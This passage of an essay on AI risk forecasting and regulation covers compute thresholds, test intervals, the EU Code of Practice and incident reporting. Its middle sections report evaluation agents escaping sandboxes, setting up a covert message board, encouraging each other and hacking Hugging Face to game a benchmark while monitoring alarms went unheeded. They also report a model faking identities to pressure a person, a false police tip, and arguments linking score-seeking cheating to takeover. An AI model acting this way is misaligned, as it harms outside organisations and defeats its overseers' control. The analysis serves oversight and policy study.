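where the constants $K$ and $c$ come from the riskiest prompts in the test. The left side is the model's loss on the harmful answer, so the formula is a kind of scaling law with the number of prompts in place of compute.

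In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.001% probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% probability. The loss on that answer has fallen from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it is about 1.5 at a million prompts, which corresponds to a probability of 22%. One of those million users would therefore send a prompt that produces the harmful answer about one time in five.

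The researchers' forecasts worked for several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, over as much as a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. That improves on counting failures, but a developer with 100,000 test prompts would need to extrapolate ten-thousandfold to reach a billion. The test prompts must also resemble the ones that users will send, which is doubtful when attackers invent new ones or people start using a product for something else. Somebody also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method could not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, even though it was common, unless OpenAI had been looking for it.

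### The break-in at Hugging Face

The formula for rare faults also assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. This assumption was badly wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of them had no internet access and no approved way to contact other agents.

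On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal software server, asking other agents for a missing file. The server gradually became a message board. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet through the same server, and agents began sharing such methods on the board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

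On 4 July the agents' activity brought the server down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. The next day one of them took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, to look for test answers. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Over the following days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one of them and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

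Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day it linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

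The agents were trying to do well on ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the secret text that counted as an answer, because it was easy to work out from code on the internet. They had also read that the graders checked whether a solution used the intended method, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores.

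OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The company locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed large training runs and now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

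### What a forecast could have said in June

In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that several cyber benchmarks had already shown that leading models could carry out such an attack, but that its exact details would have been hard to predict. A forecaster who knew the models' hacking scores exactly would have known that a break-in was possible, but not that it would happen in July, during a test, for the sake of a score.

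The outcome depended heavily on conditions that capability scores don't include. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, even though the model's ability was the same. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff, based on the model's written reasoning, more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had not turned on that kind of monitoring for these evaluations.

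The message board made rare behaviour much more consequential. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would leave a note for others (an invented figure). Among 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one does. If each agent works alone, the result is one odd note. If the others can read the note and reply, the behaviour of the most unusual agent can spread to hundreds. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Tests of a single agent would not have revealed this influence of one agent on another.

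All of this happened before any release and about seven weeks before OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Safeguards that start at release would not have prevented it, because the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released.

### Other companies, and a much weaker model

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to look at their own records. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists what they found. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked into three organisations during security exercises. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet because of a misconfigured test and hacked another company. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords.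 The startup Irregular had run the tests in both the Meta and Google cases.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. But the rate is a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because it depends on how many of the runs left a path to the internet open by mistake.

Another case on the list required no hacking skill. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the form for tips, falsely indicating that it might have information about a case. The site's system marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it, but a slightly more convincing message might have got through. Almost any model that can fill in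 a web form could have submitted a false tip like this.

### Lapses in security, or something worse

Many critics think these incidents show that companies were careless. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, attributes the break-ins to flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. Considerable evidence supports this view. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, left its monitors off and let the evaluation continue after an alarm. The test's design also contributed, since some tasks may have had no solution and agents had little reason to give up. On this view, companies need better sandboxes and quicker responses.

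Christiano sees the Hugging Face attack as an early form of something more dangerous. He helped to invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes only teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In his account, the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences he sees are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take full control.

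The agents in these incidents broke rules to pass a test, which may be very different from seeking power. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports Christiano's answer that the incidents so far have caused "very small-scale harms", but that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems could cause irreversible ones. A score-seeking system could come to treat the people who might stop it as another obstacle.

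The two explanations can both be partly right, but they lead to different expectations. If the trouble was mostly poor security, incidents should become rare once companies repair their test environments, whereas if it was mostly the models' training, agents should keep finding new ways around the repairs. The evidence from July somewhat favours Christiano's explanation, since the agents had a new message board within days of OpenAI's first repair, though OpenAI had not yet understood what it was repairing. The later evidence is mixed. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions than Mythos 5, which created fake identities during a test in the summer to pressure a person into approving malicious software. But in September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's unauthorised behaviour, a month after announcing more training against such behaviour.

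Christiano's forecasts are much less precise than his account of the mechanism. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. In the lectures he said that developing AI as fast as possible would make a takeover something like a coin toss, that he hoped for much better, and that every such number is a subjective opinion. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which the agents attacked, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe near zero. He has a business reason to defend open models. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out that measuring containment failures does not give a rate for future catastrophes and that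 Delangue's estimate is a personal one.

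## What a regulator needs to predict, and what it can observe instead

Officials already have to decide which developers to regulate, how often to require tests and what to do when something goes wrong, even though Christiano and Delangue disagree on the chance of a catastrophe. Most of these decisions need only forecasts that are much easier to make than Christiano's, and some need none. Officials need to forecast a danger when preparing for it takes longer than the time between first seeing it and the harm it causes. Otherwise, they can watch for it and respond.

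### Which developers to cover

A law has to specify which developers it covers before anyone knows what their next models can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and propose a different use for each.

Koessler and colleagues would use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute, only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Capability thresholds would decide when a developer has to add safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself. For example, a model must not raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are the most principled of the three, but estimates of risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use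 risk thresholds mainly to help set their capability thresholds.

This division of labour makes sense because the measures that best track harm become available last. A developer knows its compute before training but can test capabilities only once the model exists. To estimate risk, it also needs information about attackers and victims, much of which governments hold.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP, described by Georgetown University's CSET, marks general-purpose models with lighter duties. DeepMind's Chinchilla took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a seventeenth of the higher threshold. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would reach $10^{25}$ FLOP with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens.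 The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will, and must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

Heim and Koessler (2024) make a mostly practical case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Developers can calculate compute easily and estimate it before training starts, and cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because the model would be worse. Large training runs are also expensive, so the threshold spares small companies. At 2024 rental prices, they put the computing cost of a $10^{25}$ FLOP run at roughly $7 million, excluding staff and experiments.

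Heim and Koessler were replying in part to the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. They partly agree with her, and cite her for the point that compute is only a "very crude proxy", because it tracks loss imperfectly, loss tracks capabilities imperfectly, and capabilities track risk imperfectly.

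Suppose each of these three links has a correlation of 0.8 and their errors are unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk is then $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, so compute accounts for about a quarter of the variation in risk. That is far too little to decide which of two models may go on sale, but enough for officials to decide where to look first. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final requirements, so their defence supports a notification rule but not a ban.

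Caputo makes a different objection, that the law was written for a kind of progress that was ending. Pretraining had been the main source of new abilities, so officials could track the leading companies by their chips. He argues that once reasoning models improved without much larger pretraining runs, the $10^{25}$ threshold might miss the real source of a model's abilities, unless officials interpret the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute quite broadly. The Act also regulates "models", while the danger may come from the software and tools around them.

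Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute is the weak spot in their proposal. It was reasonable at the time because post-training took little compute. In the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, it took 14% as much as pretraining. But they also knew that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Suppose a developer now uses $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning. The total of $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ is over the threshold, but a regulator that counts only pretraining would not hear about the model. The recitals of the EU Act favour counting everything, which now looks like the better choice. Heim and Koessler foresaw that pretraining might matter less one day, but they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually over an extended period,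 and the shift towards post-training began within months.

So far, the bigger practical problem has been that the line covers too many models. In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* judged that it covered every leading model at the time. The experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, had assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. The European think tank interface counted about 33 models above the line. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one company can have several models. But the drafters expect hundreds of models above $10^{25}$ within a few years. In a statement that accompanies the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urge the Commission to update the line, let companies contest the presumption quickly and consider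 measures other than compute.

It isn't obvious whether the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring smaller companies over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Officials don't have to get this exactly right, because the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold can therefore still come under the rules, provided someone notices it.

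### How often to test

Once the law covers a developer, the developer has to test its models often enough that none goes from safe to dangerous between tests. Nobody can test continuously, so the developer should act while a model's ability is still somewhat below the real danger threshold. The faster ability can grow before the next test, the larger that margin should be.

If ability doubles every $d$ months and $T$ months pass between tests, it grows between them by a factor of

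$$M = 2^{T/d}$$

Suppose a test finds a model just below the level at which the developer acts, so the developer carries on. By the next test, its models are $M$ times as capable. To keep them below the danger threshold, the developer has to set its action level at that threshold divided by $M$. With a four-month doubling time and six months between tests, $M$ is $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8. With METR's 89-day doubling time, it is about 4.

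The calculation should use the fastest growth that seems plausible, because a median estimate would make the margin too small about half the time. $T$ should also include the time a developer needs to put new safeguards in place after finding the danger.

| Time between tests, plus time to add safeguards | Margin if ability doubles every 4 months | Margin if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
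| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 6.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 17 times |

If the danger threshold is 160-hour tasks and tests are six months apart, a developer has to act well before models reach the threshold. It has to act when they can do tasks of about 57 hours if task length doubles every four months, or 39 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Both figures halve if better software could also double the length of task a finished model can do. Acting this early may mean adding safeguards too soon. A developer that prepares for an 89-day doubling when the true figure is four months acts about eight months before models would reach the threshold.

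A margin like this only covers growth, and measurement uncertainty can be a bigger problem. An evaluator with an interval as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't tell whether a model was above or below a 39-hour trigger. In that case, adding more and longer tasks would improve safety more than testing again with the same ones. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it may not cover the kind of sudden jump that people worry about in hacking or biology. Developers therefore need to test before every important release as well as on a schedule.

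The first company policies instead tied testing to "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that a run with twice the algorithmic efficiency counts double. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's framework of December 2023 after every twofold one. Google DeepMind, in May 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase. In Heim and Koessler's figures, the compute of large training runs grew about fourfold a year. If better algorithms added a further threefold gain, effective compute grew twelvefold a year, and tests would fall due roughly every seven months for Anthropic, three for OpenAI and nine for Google DeepMind.

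The rules made sense as long as capability followed effective compute. But Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute is much harder to measure than raw compute, and it was a poor guide to what a company could gain from reinforcement learning or better tools. Google DeepMind's rule already had a second trigger, based on months of fine-tuning progress. In October 2024 Anthropic added a six-month limit on how long such improvements could build up without a full assessment. OpenAI dropped the twofold rule in its 2025 framework, which ties testing to new frontier models and to significant changes in a model's capability or deployment.

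Under the EU's Code, companies run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as dates, stages of development, amounts of compute or the opening of access to new users. They also have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed, a better one is due within a month or the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. The Code doesn't give a number for the safety margin, but it requires the margin to allow for factors including improvements after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. METR (2025) asks for appropriate safety margins in a sample framework based partly on the Code.

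So the regulator needs a forecast here, but only of the fastest growth over the next six months or so. It can check that forecast twice a year and shorten the interval if growth speeds up.

### When a model will reach the next danger level

Officials may have to hire specialists, build secure places for testing dangerous models or negotiate with other governments, and these tasks need more notice than a testing schedule can give. Officials therefore want to know roughly when a company's models will reach a more dangerous level, and the Code asks companies to estimate this.

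The duty is in Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full. A company that signs the Code must include in its safety framework "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models". Companies have to define these tiers by what a model can do, so they are much like capability thresholds. For each risk, the company must define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so there is always a next one to forecast.

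A company can give its estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, it must use its best efforts to collect information that would improve the estimate.

This is better than asking outsiders to forecast, because the company knows its own plans for compute and post-training. But a company that expects stricter rules at the next level may prefer to forecast a late date, and because its own staff decide when a model has crossed, it has some control over whether its forecast comes true. Vaguely worded tiers make the date even harder to pin down. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company whose framework matched the best existing practice on every one of their criteria would still score only a little over half.

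The Commission could discourage wishful dates by checking companies' forecasts against what happens. The Code doesn't require this, but it does require a changelog whenever a framework changes, so the old estimates won't be lost. Suppose ten companies each forecast the next crossing for four kinds of risk, giving date ranges they consider 90% likely to be right. About 36 of the 40 ranges should contain the actual date. If only 20 do, officials would know to widen the next set. They would need to interpret the result carefully, because one new method, such as reasoning models in 2024, could make all 40 forecasts wrong in the same direction.

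The duty seems to need work to become useful. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the taskforce of companies that signed the Code, which the Commission's AI Office chairs, discussed these estimates at its third meeting. The article presents the estimates as a proposal, although the duty has been in the Code since July 2025, which suggests that companies and officials are still working out how to carry it out. The Commission is also considering industry-wide forecasts, which would give officials a date to work with while hiding each company's plans, and would average out some individual errors.

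An error of several months is usually tolerable. If an office needs nine months to hire a team and the threshold is forecast to be 10 to 24 months away, the office should start hiring now, and a more exact date within that range wouldn't change the decision. Near the threshold, frequent tests replace the forecast.

### Whether a release is acceptable

To decide whether a release is acceptable, a regulator in principle needs to predict how much harm it will do and compare that with a limit. This is the last step of the chain, where forecasts are worst. Koessler and colleagues describe the British nuclear industry as an example of one that works this way. A plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But nuclear engineers have decades of operating records and know how their plants fail, while AI developers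 have few past incidents to learn from and a poor understanding of why their systems fail.

It is hard to turn a limit on harm into a limit on ability when the number of attacks is uncertain. In the earlier invented case of 1,000 attacks a year that each cost $1 million when they succeed, each extra percentage point of success adds $10 million in damage. If officials accept at most $5 million more, a model may raise the success rate by half a point. But if there could be anywhere from 500 to 2,000 attacks, the limit could be anywhere from a full point to a quarter of one, a fourfold uncertainty that exists before anyone has tested the model.

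Koessler and colleagues also worry that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low risk estimates. One of their remedies is to split the work. For a biological weapon, one expert would estimate the added risk in acquiring the material and another the added risk in releasing it, so neither would know which estimate would get the model approved.

The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it accepts a label such as "moderate" as an estimate. This is realistic, but it makes the duty easy to meet. The rules therefore depend more on things that officials can check. A company sets its tiers by capability, tests the model with a safety margin and adds the safeguards it promised for that tier. It may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it must explain that judgement to the AI Office.

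In that explanation, the company has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, it might write that a release is acceptable as long as nobody has published a way around its biology safeguards. Nobody can forecast whether someone will, but officials can watch for it. If it happens, the company has to reassess the model and update its report.

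Regulators can also draw on independent audits. Under the Code, companies give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as no riskier than one already judged safe are exempt. Companies also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. An audit's value depends on what evidence the auditor can see and publish, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish in 2026. Regulators are in a stronger position if they can demand the documents themselves.

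A company can also argue that its model is no riskier than others already on the market. This argument doesn't require an absolute estimate of risk, and it is fair for a model that is clearly weaker than its rivals. But it can go wrong if every company uses it. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. If each release is 5% riskier than the riskiest one before it, the risk doubles after about 14 releases, even though no single company has raised it much.

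Liability leaves the forecasting to the company. Courts decide after the harm has happened, so the regulator doesn't have to predict it, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to make its own best estimate beforehand. Heim and Koessler think liability rules should apply regardless of a model's compute. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. However, a victim has to show that the model caused the harm, which is hard when the attacker might have managed without it. A company also can't pay more than it has. If a disaster costs $100 billion and the developer can pay $10 billion, it faces only a tenth of the cost and will take more risk than it should. Liability therefore suits frequent, moderate harms such as fraud, but officials still have to require safeguards in advance against rare disasters.

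### How long everyone else has to prepare

Hospitals, banks and water companies need to know when attackers will be able to use a dangerous AI capability more than when the first model will gain it. A closed model's safeguards can hold attackers back only until an open-weight model has the same capability.

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report of December 2025 put the gap at four to eight months. These estimates are of general ability, and an open model could trail by more at a particular dangerous skill, especially if its developer removed the relevant research from the training data. An open model could also do better on public tests than in use. Both figures predate the models of 2026, so they are best treated as evidence that the gap is months rather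 than years.

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at CSET, calls this period an adaptation buffer and argues that governments should use it to strengthen defences instead of trying to stop the technology from spreading permanently. The length of the buffer determines which preparations need a forecast. If a preparation takes $L$ months and the buffer lasts $W$ months, people have to start $L - W$ months before the first closed model has the ability. When $L$ is smaller than $W$, they can wait until they observe the ability in a model.

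Suppose the gap is six months. A software company that needs one month to repair newly found flaws can wait for the closed model to find them. A health service that needs 24 months to replace old computers has to start 18 months before anyone has seen the danger, so it needs a forecast. The forecast doesn't have to be very good, because changing the estimate of the gap from three months to eight moves the starting date by only five months in a two-year project.

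The ability would spread even if no company released an open model. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a $10^{26}$ FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024, and cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, the computing cost of pretraining an equally capable model would fall to about $17 million after one year, $4 million after two and $1 million after three. The threefold figure is an assumption, and a newcomer would also need skilled staff and data. But rules for a dozen large companies would probably only delay the spread.

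*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts the measures people can take in that time into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For an attack on a hospital's computers, police could go after the criminal group, the hospital could repair the flaw before anyone uses it, and backups could restore the records afterwards. Measures like backups hardly depend on a forecast, because they are useful whenever the attack comes and whether or not the attacker uses AI. A forecast matters more for expensive measures against one specific danger, such as a stockpile of treatments for a particular disease, which may expire before anybody needs them.

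Adaptation can fail even with a better forecast, because institutions often don't act on the warnings they already have. A three-month buffer is of little use to an organisation that takes a year to approve a budget. Officials would probably gain more by shortening $L$, for example by agreeing on emergency funds in advance, than by refining the estimate of $W$.

### What to do after an incident

Reporting and recall don't require a forecast, because the harm, or at least the failure, has already happened. The Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

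| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. California has a similar law, SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

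These reporting deadlines start only when somebody notices the incident. At OpenAI, more than two months passed between the agents' first note and the company's discovery that they had attacked Hugging Face, and a five-day deadline would have run only from the discovery. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, and it isn't clear that the EU's duties apply to a model that its developer keeps off the market. If they don't, the rules don't cover the kind of model behind the most serious known failure. The Code does better at spreading warnings once an incident is disclosed, because a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is a reason for a company to reassess its own. Anthropic did much the same when it searched its evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure.

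Reports also supply some of the data that forecasts of harm lack. If officials receive 12 reports of a certain kind of breach in a year, and such breaches happen independently, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 6 to 21 a year. The top of that range is less than four times the bottom, while human and AI estimates of the added risk from ransomware could differ more than tenfold. Reports help much less with rare disasters, because a year with no catastrophe rules out only rates above about three a year, which everyone already knew were too high.

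The Commission can also act on what it learns, because its powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall of a closed model can work within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Releasing weights is therefore the one decision where officials can't correct a bad forecast after seeing the result. It needs a wider safety margin than other releases, including an allowance for whatever users will add to the model over the following years.

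The table sets out the forecasts behind each decision, with rough figures for notice and error.

| Decision | Step of the chain it relies on | Notice needed | Error it can bear | Can observation replace the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers to cover | A rough link from compute to risk | Weeks before training or release | Large, if officials can add or remove models | Mostly, by counting compute and designating exceptions |
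| How often to test | Growth in capability | About six months | Small on the fast side, since the margin has to hold | Partly, by testing more often |
| When a model will reach the next danger level | Capability to threshold | One to two years | Several months | Only near the threshold |
| Whether a closed release is acceptable | Threshold to harm | Weeks before release | Large, if the developer can withdraw the model | Partly, through tests, audits and stated conditions |
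| Whether to release a model's weights | Threshold to harm, over several years | Before release, with no second chance | Small | No |
| When the public must be ready | The spread of an ability to open models | Preparation time minus the open-model gap | Months for long projects | Yes, where preparation is faster than the spread |
| What to do after an incident | None, because the failure has happened | None | None to bear | Yes, if someone detects the incident |
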